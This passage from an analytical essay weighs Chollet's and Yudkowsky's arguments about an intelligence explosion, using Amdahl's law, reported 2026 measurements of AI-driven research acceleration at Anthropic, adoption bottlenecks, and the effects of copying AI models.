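The dispute about children is more evenly balanced. Yudkowsky compares a child's need for company with the visual system's need for light in infancy. Evolution could rely on both being present, so a child's failure to develop without them doesn't show how much information they supply. That is a fair objection to Chollet's inference, but people do get number words and written law from other people, so his account of where human knowledge comes from still holds. It gives little reason to expect the same limit on a machine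 that starts with much of the written record.

Yudkowsky's best example of one system outpacing a culture is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed what generations of players had worked out. The proofs of 2026 extend the point to mathematics, but in both fields a program can check the result without laboratory experiments.

He also recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. The game is good evidence that groups waste much of their members' ability. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so his win still depended on a society.

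The two men partly address different questions about the pace of science. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially, but that is compatible with a steady flow of discoveries in physics. He accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly steady and, with little evidence, blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow a single unified mind.

Chollet's inference has a gap of its own. If steady progress requires ever more effort, a sudden jump in effort should still produce a burst of progress. Suppose that effort normally grows at a rate g, and that discoveries get harder just fast enough to keep progress steady. If effort jumps by a factor K and then resumes its usual growth, the progress made in t years, measured in years of ordinary progress, is:

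ln(1 + K(e^(gt) − 1)) / g

If effort grew by 4% a year (an invented figure), a thousandfold jump in effort would produce about 95 years of ordinary progress in the first year, and the lead would eventually level off at about 176 years. The record of science is therefore compatible with something that would feel like an explosion, provided that extra effort can replace everything else research needs. Chollet claims that it can't, because of bottlenecks, and this is the part of his essay that Yudkowsky's examples don't refute.

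Chollet has kept his argument about bottlenecks. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His later criticism was more about methods than society. In Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, he argued that language models would never be truly intelligent, though other approaches might be.

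*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints Chollet's remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". This remark fits poorly with the essay, because ideas matter a great deal if one company's choice of method can delay progress by up to a decade. Chollet made all these remarks before the mathematical results of 2026, so they don't show how he would explain those results.

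### The part of research that cannot go faster

Computer engineers have a formula for Chollet's bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one year. A share s of the work cannot go any faster, and something speeds up the rest by a factor of k. The project now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so the overall speed-up is:

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is 0.2 and k is 100, research goes about 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast mind could not speed up research by more than a factor of 1/s, which is five here.

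| Share that cannot go faster | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. Under the formula, that speedup requires s to be about 2%, which is low for any field that has to wait for experiments.

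What belongs in s depends on the field. A drug trial lasts as long as the disease takes to respond, and a large training run can occupy a company's computers for months. Researchers also have to check results. Lean has made this much faster for proofs, but not for judgements about which problem to work on. They have to persuade colleagues, and mathematicians could not use the ideas in the Unique Games proof until somebody understood them. They also have to wait for investors or governments to decide to provide money. Adoption belongs in s if the goal is to cure patients, but not if it is only to identify a promising drug.

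The slow part's share also changes once people try to reduce it. In the example with s = 0.2, the slow part takes up 96% of the shortened project, so everyone has a strong reason to work on it. Halving s to 0.1 nearly doubles the speed-up, to 9.2. A very capable mind could help by designing smaller experiments or predicting which ones will fail. It could not speed up a five-year follow-up of patients, though it might find an earlier sign of the outcome.

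### Measurements inside an AI company

Companies have now automated much of AI research, so it is a good place to look for the slow part. Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

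The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't properly check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

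Doubling the speed of the whole process takes a much larger gain in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's abilities depend on training computation as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster than before. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). With computing fixed, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in progress, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

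Cotra compares this to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. A team of ten people would achieve much less because they would have to coordinate. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched the gain however many people it hired. If she is right, faster individual work can achieve something a larger society can't, which counts against the strongest social claim.

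Amdahl's law and Cotra's model fit these figures about equally well but predict different futures. If labour is 12 times more productive and algorithms improve 2.5 times faster, then under Amdahl's law s is about 35% and the ceiling is 2.9, so research could accelerate only a little more. Cotra's model has no ceiling, because extra thought can partly replace experiments, and another tenfold gain in labour would make progress about three times faster again. METR's failure to find a bottleneck favours her model, but another year of measurements would be much better evidence.

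Computing for experiments may explain more of the acceleration than METR allowed. Tadepalli uses a similar model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With computing fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubles its computing, it needs only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more computing, and that counting this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If so, even a tireless mind would soon have to wait for experiments to finish if it had a fixed number of chips.

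People are also becoming a bottleneck. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, and twice as much output would have filled all of it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which reduces the reading but requires them to trust the tools.

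A single percentage may not show how much people still contribute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate. If that 26 percent had become instantaneous and the rest had not changed, research would be only 1.35 times faster, so AI must also be speeding up work that people lead.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating such figures as a sign that an intelligence explosion is approaching. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, leaving them the tasks in between, which are essential but hard to define. He cites programming as a precedent, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but teams release software only moderately faster and users have not clearly benefited. The precedent is useful but not decisive, because a company can measure improvements in a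 model more easily than improvements in its customers' experience.

Direct measures of AI progress also contradict the steady, linear progress that Chollet expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster than others. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, so it may reflect one good idea rather than a machine improving itself.

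### A slow society and a fast machine

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a social limit that is easy to confuse with Collins's. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's progress. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as a problem to work on, and ask whether regulators could accept more testing by simulation.

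The historical case for this view is strong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals.

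But a company could build a system able to do the range of human intellectual work years before hospitals or courts allow its use, so slow adoption is not evidence that human-level AI is far away. Someone could accept Collins's claim about what a machine can become and reject Kapoor and colleagues' claim about what happens after people have built it, or the reverse.

The two limits are linked in a few ways. Customers' payments help fund the next model, so slow adoption can leave developers with less computing power. Some abilities also depend on experience of real work, as the sepsis tool's developer found when hospitals started using the tool. A machine kept out of a profession might never learn what its members know but have not written down.

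Kapoor and colleagues also tested ability directly by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and how well it does on other tasks. If the gap persists, it will matter more for reaching human-level AI than any of their arguments about institutions. However, they plan to repeat the test with better models, and results elsewhere have gone out of date within months.

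### When the mind can be copied

Chollet and Yudkowsky both compare one mind with a civilisation, but an AI model isn't clearly either one. Yudkowsky pointed out that each new human has to "start over from scratch", whereas software can copy its learned knowledge. A company can copy a trained model in the time it takes to move a file, then run thousands of copies at once.

Copying also changes how a group learns. Suppose 1,000 people each discover one useful lesson. For everyone to know all of them, each person has to learn 999 lessons from the others, for a total of 999,000 acts of learning. Developers can instead train one model on the records of 1,000 copies and then replace every copy with that model, which takes only 1,000 acts of learning, one per lesson. No human society can do this, and it avoids the problem Chollet raised about science, that each generation spends longer catching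 up.

Today's systems have only part of this advantage because they lack continual learning and a reliable way to tell good lessons from bad ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

Running more copies of an AI will not by itself supply new ideas either. *From AGI to ASI* calculates that if recent trends lasted another decade, then for every copy running today, developers could run more copies than there are people alive. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Narayanan expects AI to make this problem worse in science, because researchers who all consult similar models will come to have similar ideas. Developers could train the copies on different material and give them different experiences,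 but the more the copies diverge, the harder it is to merge what they have learned.

Such a system could be considered one mind, because its copies have the same parameters, and so the same skills and much the same character. It could also be considered a society, because the copies work on different problems and each learns what another is thinking only when it receives a message. Yudkowsky thought the distinction mattered little, since a hundred agents that pursue a goal coherently have the same effect on the world as one. He is right if the question is how powerful the system is, but the distinction matters more for Collins's claim that engineers need to build social machines.

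If the system is one mind, it still depends on human society, which supplied most of what it first learned and continues to supply its chips, its experiments and many of the checks on its work. But this dependence no longer shows that the missing piece is social, just as a physicist's dependence on the electricity company doesn't show that physics is a kind of power generation.

If a group of copies of one AI system is a society, engineers have made one by copying a file, so Collins would be right that advanced intelligence is social but wrong that its builders must understand this first. He could object that copies which share everything don't need to learn each other's customs or earn each other's trust, so they are not a society in his sense. That is reasonable, but to doubt on those grounds that the system could reach human-level AI, he would have to name some intellectual work that requires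 learning customs or earning trust. The best candidate is judging which unproven ideas deserve attention, because a thousand copies with the same taste would all overlook the same idea.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. At Anthropic in 2026, the "self" was a company where people and copies of Claude shared the work and competed for the same computers. Narayanan notes that, by the company's own figures, no research had yet reached the highest level of automation.
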